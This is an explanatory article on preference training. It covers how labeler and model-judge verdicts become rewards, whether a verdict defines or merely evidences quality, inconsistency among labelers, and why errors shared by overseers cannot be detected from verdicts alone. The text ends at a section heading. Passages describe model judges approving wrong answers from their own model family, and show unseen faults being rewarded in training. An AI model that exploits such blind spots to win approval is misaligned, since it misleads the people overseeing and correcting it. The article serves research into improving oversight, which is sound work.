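# Human verdicts in AI preference training: evidence, definition and the correction of unseen errors

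## How a human verdict becomes a training signal

Preference training refers to methods that shape an AI model's behavior using judgments about which of its outputs are better. Developers apply it mainly to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, but a model that does this well may still ignore instructions or make up facts. So people, or other models in their place, compare and grade its answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give answers like those graded highly. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

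The people who grade AI responses make mistakes, and some of these go unnoticed. Courts have a similar problem, because a judgment has to end a dispute even though it may be wrong. The law therefore has rules for appeals and for reopening closed cases. How much such rules could help in AI training depends on how a grader's verdict enters the training.

The overseer is whoever judges the outputs, whether a hired labeler, an expert or another model. A verdict is one recorded judgment, such as "A is better than B" or "this answer is correct". The policy is the model being trained.

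### From comparisons to a score

Reinforcement learning trains a program to maximize a number called a reward. In a video game, the reward can be the score. Most of what people want from a machine has no such score, so Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used human judgments instead. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to pick the one they preferred. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

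OpenAI researchers then applied the method to language. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors as labelers. The labelers first wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, the labelers ranked the model's outputs on about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts which output a labeler would prefer. Finally, the fine-tuned GPT-3 answered 31,000 further prompts, and the reward model scored the answers without human involvement. Labelers preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Human preferences are still part of the process at Anthropic, which lists "preference selection" among its crowd workers' tasks in the system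 card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026).

Developers ask for comparisons because picking the better of two answers is much easier than writing a good one. But a comparison carries little information. Nathan Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that the chosen answer is often not correct. It only has to be preferred to the alternative, and both may be wrong.

To turn many comparisons into one scale, most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

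P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The left side is the probability that the overseer prefers output A to output B. On the right, r(A) and r(B) are the outputs' numerical scores, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number z into a probability (e is the constant 2.718...). Two outputs with equal scores each win half the time. An output that leads by 1 point wins about 73% of comparisons, and one that leads by 2 wins about 88%. Christiano and colleagues compared this to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. As with Elo, the predictions depend only on the gap between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change them, and a score of 5 means nothing by itself.

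The scores come from fitting the formula to the recorded verdicts. For each comparison the developers compute a loss, a penalty for bad prediction:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here "chosen" is the output the overseer preferred, "rejected" is the other one, and log is the natural logarithm. The loss is about 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen output 2 points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to minimize the average loss over the dataset, which amounts to making the recorded verdicts as probable as possible under the model. The training target is the verdict, so if a labeler chose an answer because she missed a false statement in it, the loss penalizes the reward model for ranking that answer lower, just as it would if the answer were sound.

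### From the score to the policy

The reward model now scores outputs in place of the overseer, and the policy learns to produce outputs that score well. Developers usually limit how far the policy can go to raise its score. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. They did this to keep the policy's outputs varied and to keep them similar to those the reward model was trained on. The policy is trained to maximize the average score minus β times the drift, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

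This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use as the starting point of their method:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

For a given prompt, y is one possible answer and π(y) is the probability that the best policy gives it. The reference probability π_ref(y) is the probability that the starting model gives it, r(y) is the answer's score, and exp(r(y)/β) is e raised to the power r(y)/β. The number β (beta) sets how heavily training penalizes drift from the starting model. Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since Z is the same for every answer to the prompt, people often omit it and write that π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

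The formula holds because the quantity to maximize equals β · log Z minus β times the divergence between the policy and the right-hand side of the formula. The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the policy matches the formula, so that policy is the best one.

Training multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score. If two answers were equally likely at the start and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring answer ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other with β = 1, 7.4 times with β = 0.5, and about 22,000 times with β = 0.1. An answer that the starting model would never give has π_ref(y) = 0, so its probability stays at zero however high its score. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language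 Models*, report a similar limit in practice, where reinforcement learning succeeds only if the base model already gives the wanted behavior enough probability.

Real training only approximates this optimum, and it can do so in more than one way. Direct preference optimization, introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The optimum is the same, and the verdicts play the same role.

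### Rubrics, model judges and automatic tests

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes three sources of reward for reinforcement learning: human feedback, verifiable rewards and rubrics. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic test, such as a program that compares a mathematics answer with the known solution or runs code to see if it works. A rubric is a written list of criteria for tasks that have no such test. Another language model, called the judge, usually decides which criteria an answer meets.

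Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the arithmetic for one common version. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + ... + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + ... + w_k)

Each of the k criteria has a weight w and a score c, which is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. In the experiments, which covered medicine and science, language models wrote 7 to 20 criteria per prompt from a reference answer. An "essential" criterion had a weight of 1.0, an "important" one 0.7 and an "optional" one 0.3. If there is one criterion of each kind, an answer that meets all but the optional one scores 1.7/2.0, or 0.85. An automatic test is the special case with a single criterion. In one variant, the judge read the criteria and gave a single overall grade. Models trained on these grades scored up to 31% higher,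 in relative terms, on a medical benchmark than models trained on grades from a judge that was given no criteria.

All of these devices issue verdicts. A widely used prompt for model judges, reproduced in *Lecture 2* of Lambert's course on RLHF, tells the model to explain itself and then output a "final verdict" of A, B or a tie. All of these devices can also approve a bad answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), cites a finding that model judges accepted wrong answers from their own model family up to 50% of the time, even where the criteria were fully objective.

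Automated verdicts are often still judged against human ones. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) generates candidate rubrics for each pair of outputs and checks whether each rubric supports the recorded human preference. This filter is sensible as long as the preference was right. If the labeler preferred an answer because she missed its fault, a rubric that names the fault and favors the other answer would fail the check.

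### The missing term

None of these formulas contains a symbol for how good an output really is. The Bradley–Terry model relates scores to choices, and its loss compares scores with recorded choices. The formula for the policy contains the starting model, the score and β. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) make the same point about the reward model, which learns from human approval without a ground-truth rating of desirability.

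Rafailov and colleagues use "ground-truth" reward to mean the unobserved score that they assume generates the labelers' preferences. The term can mislead, because if labelers reliably prefer a confident falsehood to a hesitant truth, the falsehood has the higher ground-truth reward.

The 2017 method allows for one form of human error. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random, because people occasionally make mistakes however clear the difference. Such random errors average out over many comparisons, but a fault that the labeler cannot detect does not, because she will approve it repeatedly.

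Developers check their labelers, usually against other people. Stiennon and colleagues noted that an earlier project's labelers gave high ratings to summaries that its researchers thought were fairly poor. In response, they gave their own labelers detailed instructions and regular feedback. These labelers came to agree with the team's researchers 77% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers themselves. This improved the data, but the standard was still the researchers' own verdicts. Ouyang and colleagues state that their procedure aligns the model with the stated preferences of particular people, mostly their labelers and themselves.

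For some tasks, automatic tests give verdicts that are almost always correct, as when a program compares a sum with the known result. Even so, the training receives only "pass" or "fail", and its formulas are the same however accurate the test is. A reference solution may contain a mistake, or a set of software tests may omit the case that breaks the program. As Chen and colleagues note, a test of the final answer also passes a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning.

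### One thousand answers

A small invented example makes the gap concrete. A model gives 1,000 answers to factual questions, and a labeler approves or rejects each one.

| Answers | Number | Labeler's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 700 | Approves |
| Faulty, and the labeler notices | 200 | Rejects |
| Faulty, and the labeler does not notice | 100 | Approves |

The 200 answers in the second row contain seen errors. The 100 in the third row contain unseen errors, which the labeler does not notice with the time, knowledge and information she has. For example, an answer might cite a real court decision for a rule that the decision does not contain, and she might miss this because she has only two minutes and no law library. A lawyer with an afternoon to check the answer could notice the same error, so whether an error is unseen depends on the overseer as well as the answer.

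The labeler approves 800 answers, of which 100, or 12.5%, are wrongful approvals, meaning verdicts that accept a faulty output. The opposite mistake is a wrongful rejection, which refuses a sound output. For simplicity, the example has none. Her records show an approval rate of 80%, but only 70% of the answers are correct. The records don't show which 100 approvals were wrongful, so calculating the 12.5% requires someone who knows more about the answers than she did.

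A labeler who catches two thirds of the faulty answers is not especially careless. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which people evaluating a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even though they had unlimited time.

Having labelers compare answers instead of approving them would not help. If a labeler sees a correct answer next to one with an error she doesn't notice, she has no accuracy-based reason to prefer either, so she will choose by style or by chance. If style favors neither kind of answer, both kinds get about the same Bradley–Terry score, and the formula for the policy multiplies their probabilities by about the same factor.

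The argument so far assumes that the 100 answers are faulty, and therefore that there is a standard of correctness independent of the labeler. Few people would object to this for factual questions. But much preference training deals with tone, clarity or the quality of a poem, and Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that developers use preferences when there is no right answer. In those cases, "better" could be taken to mean simply "what the overseer prefers". If the verdict defines correctness in this way, the 100 answers may not be errors.

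## Is a verdict evidence of quality or its definition?

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart addressed a similar question in *The Concept of Law* (1961), where he responded to some skeptics who held that the law is whatever the courts say it is. He compared a court to the scorer in a game. The scorer's ruling is final, but he has a duty to apply the game's scoring rule as well as he can. If he awards a goal for a ball that missed the net, he has made a mistake, even though the goal counts.

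Hart contrasted this with an imaginary game called "scorer's discretion", where the only scoring rule is whatever the scorer chooses to apply, so the scorer may be unpredictable but can't be wrong.

A labeler's verdict allows the same two readings. On the evidential reading, it is a fallible sign of how good an output is. On the definitional reading, a good output is by definition one that she approves. In the example of the 1,000 answers, 100 of the labeler's 800 approvals were wrongful on the evidential reading, and none were on the definitional reading. The records and the training are the same either way, but the developers have a reason to look for the 100 only on the evidential reading.

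*Final But Not Infallible* (1998), a paper on judicial decisions, explains how a ruling can be mistaken and still have legal force. A judge who says "X is guilty" both declares X guilty, which changes his legal status, and asserts that he is guilty under the law, which may be false. If a court convicts an innocent man, he is legally guilty until a court sets the decision aside. Likewise, when a labeler marks an answer as better, it becomes the "chosen" answer in the loss even if she is wrong.

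Whether anyone can overturn a verdict is a separate question from whether it has a standard to meet, so a verdict that nobody reviews can be final in practice and still be wrong. Under the rules that Baseball Rules Academy's *9.01 Official Scorer (General Rules)* reproduces, a baseball scorer makes a preliminary call during the game and has 24 hours afterwards to confirm or revise it. A player or club can then ask a league official to review the "final" call. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* (Shiner, 2011) examines the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's criticism of Hart, which distinguishes two senses of "discretion": that nobody reviews a decision, or that no standard binds the person who makes it. A sergeant whose lieutenant orders him to take his five most experienced men on patrol can choose wrongly even if nobody checks. If the order is to pick any five men, he can't choose wrongly, even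 if the lieutenant later replaces some of them.

The political philosopher John Rawls drew a related distinction in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His example of imperfect procedural justice is a criminal trial. The court should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offense. That standard does not depend on the trial, but no procedure always meets it. A lottery is an example of pure procedural justice. No particular person ought to win, and whoever wins has won fairly if the organizers followed the procedure.

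Under the definitional reading, some labeling errors are still possible. A labeler may click on the wrong answer, or a software fault may swap the two answers on her screen. But on this reading, a verdict that she gives sincerely and by the proper procedure cannot be wrong about the output.

### Detecting a fact or making it one

Hart's scorer has a rulebook, but for many qualities of a text there are only people's reactions. Wright's 1987 lecture *Realism, Antirealism, Irrealism, Quasi-Realism* discusses how such reactions relate to facts, with color as one example. A thing is red if and only if normal observers would see it as red in normal circumstances. If "normal" means statistically usual, most people's responses make the thing red. But "normal" could also mean that nothing interferes with the observers' ability to detect red, in which case they detect a redness that is already there.

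Wright later named this the Euthyphro contrast, after the dialogue in which Plato's Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Piazza (2011), in *An Epistemology for the Platonist?*, gives the general form:

p ↔ (C → Jp)

Here p is any statement on the subject in question, C is the best conditions for judging it, and Jp means that people judge p to be true. Under the formula, p is true exactly when people would judge it true under C. Both sides of the dispute can agree to that. In Wright's version, Socrates thinks these conditions allow people to detect the truth, while Euthyphro thinks people's judgment under these conditions makes p true.

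Even on Euthyphro's view, only judgments made under good conditions have this power. A white wall under a red lamp looks red to everyone in the room, but it isn't red. Similarly, someone who believes people's reactions determine what is offensive can still say that a tired labeler with two minutes per item misjudged one.

Wright suggests looking at disagreements to tell which subjects have something to detect. If two people disagree about a factual matter, then at least one of them should have false or incomplete information, or have weighed it badly. He makes exceptions for vague terms and for people who demand different levels of probability before they believe something. Disagreements about humor seem different, because two people may know everything about a joke and still have different senses of humor. Someone who thinks that funniness is a matter of fact could reply that one of them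 misjudged how funny the joke was. Wright answers that this person must then explain how people detect funniness, as science explains how they see a telephone on a desk. In an interview, 3:16 AM's *Truth, Objectivity, Meaning and Realism*, he said more simply that a subject is objective if the best methods of assessing its statements force a single answer to every question. Arithmetic passes this test, but matters of taste presumably do not.

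### Whose judgment counts

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three jobs that labelers might be meant to do. On the extension model, they stand in for the system's designers, who have no time to judge every output, and try to answer as the designers would. On the evidence model, they supply information that the designers lack, such as whether a statement is true or what members of a community find offensive. On the authority model, they act as what Coyne calls a "mini-legislature", representing the public and having some right to decide how the system should behave.

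Each model has consequences for how developers should organize the labeling:

| Model | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check | How to combine verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which output best fits company policy? | Compare with the designers' own labels, or measure agreement among labelers | Usually one yes or no |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Given what you know, is this true? | Measure agreement among labelers | Usually one yes or no |
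| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Use neither agreement nor the designers' labels | Record the share of people on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | Use neither agreement nor the designers' labels | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

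Agreement among labelers is a useful check on factual questions because it suggests that they are responding to the same thing, although it cannot reveal a mistake they all make. It is a poor check on a sample meant to represent a divided public, because the people in that sample should disagree. Removing the dissenters would make the labels more uniform but a less accurate record of what the public thinks.

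Extension and authority are two ways of making a verdict definitive. Under extension, the designers' judgment is the standard. A labeler can be wrong only because the designers would have answered differently, and Coyne says they then have no reason not to overrule her. Under authority, the group's decision is the standard, and the designers have a reason to follow it even if they disagree, though a judgment about harm must still be a reasonable view of harm. The group's decision settles what the designers should do, but not necessarily what is true. Neither model by itself allows for an error that the people whose judgment is final fail to see.

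Coyne's main example of extension is the InstructGPT paper by Ouyang and colleagues. The researchers wrote the labeling instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They used 75% agreement with their own judgments as a soft cutoff for selecting labelers.

He classifies Anthropic's 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant under evidence, because the researchers hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd", which assumes that the crowd could also be wrong. Their method, taken alone, could describe a game of scorer's discretion, since they let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter the workers by agreement.

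Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, is one of his examples of authority. The method models every labeler in a dataset separately. The developer then chooses which groups determine the system's decision, such as whether a comment is toxic, and in what proportions. Gordon and colleagues argue that no system can make every user happy, so someone has to choose. Jury learning fits the authority model imperfectly because the developer picks the jury.

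Coyne considers some mixtures of the models incoherent. Authority and extension are inconsistent. If the designers select labelers who agree with them and override the rest, the labelers lose the independence that their authority requires. Extension and evidence usually conflict, because matching the designers' opinion is a different goal from matching the facts. He allows an exception for designers whose own preference is to get the facts right, who should choose labelers for their knowledge, as on the evidence model. This exception probably covers most factual questions, since few designers want a chatbot that repeats their own mistakes about medicine. The 100 unnoticed errors then count as errors by the designers' own standard, even if the designers would have missed them too.

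Authority and evidence are easier to combine. People may accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are randomly chosen citizens.

The instructions given to labelers often leave their job unclear. The InstructGPT labelers had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a labeler could judge this by company policy, her own view or the community's standards. If labelers use different standards, the dataset mixes answers to several questions. He also warns that a company can present its labelers as independent experts or representatives of the public while keeping control for itself. Responsibility for harmful outputs then appears to be shared, although the company still holds most of it.

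### A dose, a bug, an insult and a tone

Whether a verdict is evidence of quality or its definition depends on the task. When a model states a drug dose, labelers' opinions don't affect whether that dose is toxic, and a hundred labelers could approve a fatal one. Coyne recommends the evidence model here because the designers have no special knowledge of medicine.

A bug in code seems similar. A program that should sort a list but drops the last item is faulty whether or not a reviewer notices. People do decide what a program is for, and the same behavior can be a bug for one client and a feature for another. But once a client has ordered a sorting program, a reviewer can wrongly approve one that loses data, just as a scorer can misapply a rule that people have agreed on for a game.

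A labeler can be wrong even about whether a remark is offensive, though this may seem to fit the definitional reading because it depends on what people think. It depends on what a community thinks, and a single labeler can misjudge that. Suppose 60% of a community finds a song lyric offensive and a labeler approves it. She can hardly be wrong if the question was whether the lyric offends her, but her answer is false if the question was whether most people would object. Ten labelers from the same background might all give the same false answer. Coyne therefore treats offensiveness as a question that calls for evidence about a community's views, and he would record the 60% instead of reducing it to "offensive".

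Tone comes closest to scorer's discretion. *Assessment-Sensitivity and the Manifestation Challenge* (Wright, 2016) describes two men who disagree about whether stewed rhubarb is delicious. Each is right by his own taste, and it is natural to say neither is mistaken. The same goes for two labelers who disagree about whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral. Coyne thinks the designers may settle this themselves because it is their product. But if they want to know what customers like, they are asking a factual question, and labelers can again get it wrong.

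A single output can raise all of these issues. An answer about medication has a dose and a tone, and some readers may find part of it insulting. If a labeler prefers answer A to answer B because it is friendlier, but A has the wrong dose, her verdict is valid as a statement of taste but wrong about the medicine. The record contains only her judgment that A is better. Coyne recommends that developers separate these dimensions and organize the labeling differently for each. That costs more, and someone still has to decide how much a friendly tone should count against other qualities. He notes that any system with a single reward already makes this decision implicitly.

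### What the overseer would say with more time

A middle position between the two readings defines quality by the judgment the overseer would make with more time and information. The labeler who approved a false description of a court decision would have rejected it if she had had a law library and a free afternoon. On this view, her approval was an error by her own standards, so calling it an error requires no standard outside human judgment.

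In the formula p ↔ (C → Jp), the extra time and information are part of C. Piazza sets out Wright's conditions for judgment to make something true and not just detect it. C must have real content, because if it meant "whatever conditions lead people to the right answer", the formula would hold trivially for any subject. C must also not presuppose facts of the kind that the judgment is supposed to determine. The connection between judgment and truth must hold necessarily, and people must be able to know it by reflection, without checking how well the judges perform.

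Factual questions do not easily meet these conditions. If C is ten minutes with a search engine, and the labeler would then catch 60 of the 100 errors, the other 40 false answers would be correct by definition. If C is an afternoon with a law library, and she would catch 95, only five false answers would count as correct, even though none of the answers has changed. The obvious reason to prefer the afternoon is that she would find more errors, but this assumes that the errors exist whether or not she would find them. The developers could add to C an expert who points out every mistake to her, but C would then presuppose the facts that her judgment was supposed to determine.

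The middle position is more convincing for offensiveness. A labeler may approve a phrase because she doesn't know it is a slur in another dialect, and reject it as soon as she learns this. Being offensive plausibly just means that informed members of a community would object. For tone, more time may not help. A labeler who reads the same cheerful reply ten times may come to hate it, and it's not clear why her tenth reaction should count for more than her first.

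A hasty verdict in the dataset is only evidence of what an informed judgment would be, whether informed judgment detects quality or defines it. Developers who accept the middle position therefore have as much reason to look for unseen errors as those who believe that facts about quality are independent of judgment.

### Labels with no preference behind them

Both readings assume that the labeler had an opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on decades of survey research to argue that this is often false. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political question at different times often gave largely unrelated answers. Many seemed to have no stable opinion but answered anyway, and researchers call such responses non-attitudes. People may also construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to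 mind, so a different wording can produce a different preference.

To test this on AI training data, Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for cases where the same person had rated very similar items. Both datasets use scales of about 100 points, and the researchers called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%). One person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing.

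In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt and the reply were identical. The researchers classified 25 of these (57%) as non-attitudes and 14 (32%) as constructed preferences. They attributed four to carelessness or confusion about the task, and one to a real but unsettled opinion. They had selected these labels for being inconsistent, so the percentages don't apply to all labels. They also relied on the content of the conversation to classify the cases. For example, they counted an inconsistent rating of a greeting as a non-attitude because a greeting gives people little to have a preference about.

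The PluriHarms figure calls for similar caution because it comes from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of them, one prompt was more harmful than the other, so some difference in the ratings was appropriate. On the three pairs that meant the same thing, 16.7% of the ratings still differed by more than 30 points, which is a lot for a question about harm.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that such inconsistencies were not random, so averaging cannot be relied on to remove them. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the labelers gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent labelers changed the majority's classification for 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain part of this pattern, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict herself. The researchers also acknowledge that nobody has shown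 that removing these labelers produces better reward models.

These results are a serious problem for the simple view that each verdict defines quality. On that view, the same reply to "Hello" was terrible, mediocre and perfect. A defender could say that only stable preferences define quality, or could average verdicts over many occasions. Someone who picks answer A in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference for it, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such preferences can be reasonable. But both defences concede that a single verdict is evidence of something more stable.

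Unreliable verdicts are less of a problem for the evidential reading, because an unreliable labeler can still provide some evidence. But a consistent labeler can still be inaccurate. If she never notices false citations, she will approve them every time and pass any test that only checks whether she repeats her verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues note a related limit of their checks, which cannot detect that people understand "helpful" differently if each person applies her own understanding consistently.

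### Principles and discretion

Developers often write down principles, such as "avoid harm" or "be helpful", which might serve as the scoring rule. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) studied how far such principles can settle which of two responses is better. They distinguished three cases. In a consensus, at least one principle favors one response and none favors the other. In a conflict, two principles favor different responses. In the third case, no principle favors either response. A labeler needs discretion only in the last two cases. If she goes against a consensus, Buyl and colleagues call her choice arbitrary.

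OpenAI's GPT-4o decided which response was better under each of 21 principles in two datasets of human preferences about safety, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University (PKU). The principles conflicted in about 15% to 20% of pairs. When there was a consensus among the principles, the human labelers went against it in 28.9% of cases in the Anthropic data. In the PKU data, the rate was 14% to 20%, depending on whether the question was about safety, helpfulness or overall preference.

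The figures depend on GPT-4o's reading of the principles, so they don't show that labelers who overrule a clear consensus that often are playing scorer's discretion. When Buyl and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a labeler, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, which they explain by its role in defining the consensus. The 21 principles also came from a separate project and were not the labelers' instructions. A labeler who opposed the consensus may have been careless, but she may also have noticed something that GPT-4o missed, or cared about a consideration that wasn't on the list. Calling her choice an error assumes that the principles and GPT-4o's application of them were right.

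The labelers' way of resolving conflicts did not carry over well into language models. Buyl and colleagues ranked the principles by how often each one prevailed. Reward models they trained on the Anthropic data ordered 14% to 21% of the pairs of principles differently from the human labelers. For two language models trained with those reward models, the figures were 44% and 71%, slightly higher than before the training. In this test, the models chose between two given responses. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that audits on fixed responses can miss problems in what a model writes itself, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

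When one principle favors reassuring a patient and another favors referring her to a doctor, the list of principles doesn't settle which should win, but that doesn't make the labeler's choice right by definition. Shaw's *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay* discusses a 1956 essay in which Hart described discretion as reasoned, constrained decision-making, between arbitrary choice and the application of a fixed rule. On this view, a labeler who picks the reassuring answer for a patient with chest pain because it was more pleasant to read has used her discretion badly, even though no rule gave her the answer.

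A bare "A is better than B" looks the same whether the labeler weighed the principles well, weighed them badly or flipped a coin. Razeghi suggests that labelers, human or AI, should record why one principle outweighed another, much as a judge writes an opinion. A reviewer could then disagree with the reason as well as the result.

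## Why verdicts alone cannot reveal a shared error

Developers who treat verdicts as fallible evidence will want to know how inaccurate the verdicts are. Comparing overseers helps if they make different mistakes, but their agreement hides a shared error, which is a mistake that several overseers make on the same items. Collecting more verdicts of the same kind doesn't reveal it either, as the Bradley–Terry formula shows.

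### Quality plus a shared bias

Let r*(A) be the true quality of output A, and let b(A) be the number of points by which every overseer overrates it. The overseers then choose as if the output's score were r*(A) + b(A):

P(A preferred to B) = σ([r*(A) + b(A)] − [r*(B) + b(B)])

With enough verdicts, developers can learn these probabilities as exactly as they like. Each probability corresponds to exactly one gap between two scores, so the verdicts fix all the gaps. The fitted reward is therefore

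r(A) = r*(A) + b(A) + constant

Unlike the constant, the bias is harmful. If we add any quantity d(A) to the quality and subtract it from the bias, their sum and all the probabilities stay the same. So every way of dividing the score into quality and bias fits the verdicts equally well, including the one with zero bias.

For example, suppose a sound but hesitant answer has a quality of 1, and a faulty but confident one has a quality of 0. If all overseers add 2 points for confidence, the faulty answer leads by 1 point and wins about 73% of comparisons. Unbiased overseers would choose the confident answer just as often if it really were 1 point better. Collecting a million more comparisons would only make the 73% estimate more precise.

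Averaging more ratings reduces random error but not an error that all overseers share. Suppose overseers rate an answer whose true quality is 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, and their ratings have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 3. The average of 9 ratings is typically off by about 1 point, and the average of 900 by about 0.1. If every overseer also overrates the answer by 2 points, the average approaches 6 instead of 4, and the extra ratings make the developers more confident in the wrong number.

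Overseers may also differ in their biases. If one overrates an answer by 2 points and another by 5, their ratings differ by 3. But biases of 0 and 3 would produce the same ratings if the answer were 2 points better, so comparing the ratings cannot reveal the bias they share.

### Estimating error rates without the right answers

Statisticians can often identify unreliable judges without knowing the right answers. Dawid and Skene developed a method for doing this with patient records in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). The method uses a guess at each observer's error rates to estimate how likely each possible answer is to be correct, then uses those probabilities to estimate the error rates again. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

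A simple case shows where the information comes from. Three labelers approve or reject the same answers, and each is equally likely to err on correct and faulty ones. If two labelers are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, they agree with probability p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Write a = 2p − 1 for each labeler, so that a is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. Then

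2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = a₁a₂

Suppose labelers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of answers, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The products a₁a₂, a₁a₃ and a₂a₃ are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives a₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. So a₁ is 0.8, and labeler 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for labeler 2 and 70% for labeler 3. The equations would also hold if the labelers were wrong 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, so the developers have to assume that the labelers are mostly right.

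The calculation depends on the labelers' errors being independent given the truth. Suppose that 10% of the answers are misleading, so that the faulty ones among them look sound and the sound ones look faulty. The labelers judge by appearance, and their verdicts match it 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Their agreement rates are the same as before, and so are the estimates, but the estimates now measure how often each labeler's verdicts match appearance. The labelers' true accuracies are 82%, 74% and 66%.

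AI judges share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case on average. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, but they would have been right 99.99% of the time if their errors were independent.

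Kohli summarizes the loss with a standard formula from survey statistics:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of judges, ρ is the average correlation between their errors, and n_eff is the number of independent judges who would provide about as much information as the panel. With k = 9 and ρ = 0.391, n_eff is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise n_eff above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72% of the time, about 22 percentage points lower than if the errors had been independent. Across four datasets, the Dawid–Skene method and votes weighted by accuracy closed at most 11% of such gaps.

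More accurate judges are not necessarily more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies. Each was right on 91% to 93% of a set of comparisons, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and their n_eff was only 1.4. Weaker open-weight models made quite different errors from the leading ones. A mixed panel of eleven had an n_eff of 3.8, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three strong judges (91.5% against 93.3%).

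Some methods allow for dependence between judges. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three judges, two of which share training data and prompts. A method that assumes independence counts their agreement as two separate pieces of evidence and chooses the wrong label, while one that models the dependence chooses the right label. *JABER* (2026) describes a related method that tries to separate the quality of an answer from factors that influence several judges at once. Such methods can help when some judges don't share the error. If all of them share it, the verdicts still contain only the sum r* + b, and any separation of the two terms depends on an assumption about how the bias behaves.

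Kohli, like Hossain and colleagues, could measure shared errors only because reference answers were available. Kohli's reference answers were the majority votes of 100 people per question. If most of those people made the same mistake, Kohli counted it as the correct answer and marked a judge that avoided it as wrong.

### Overlap and agreement

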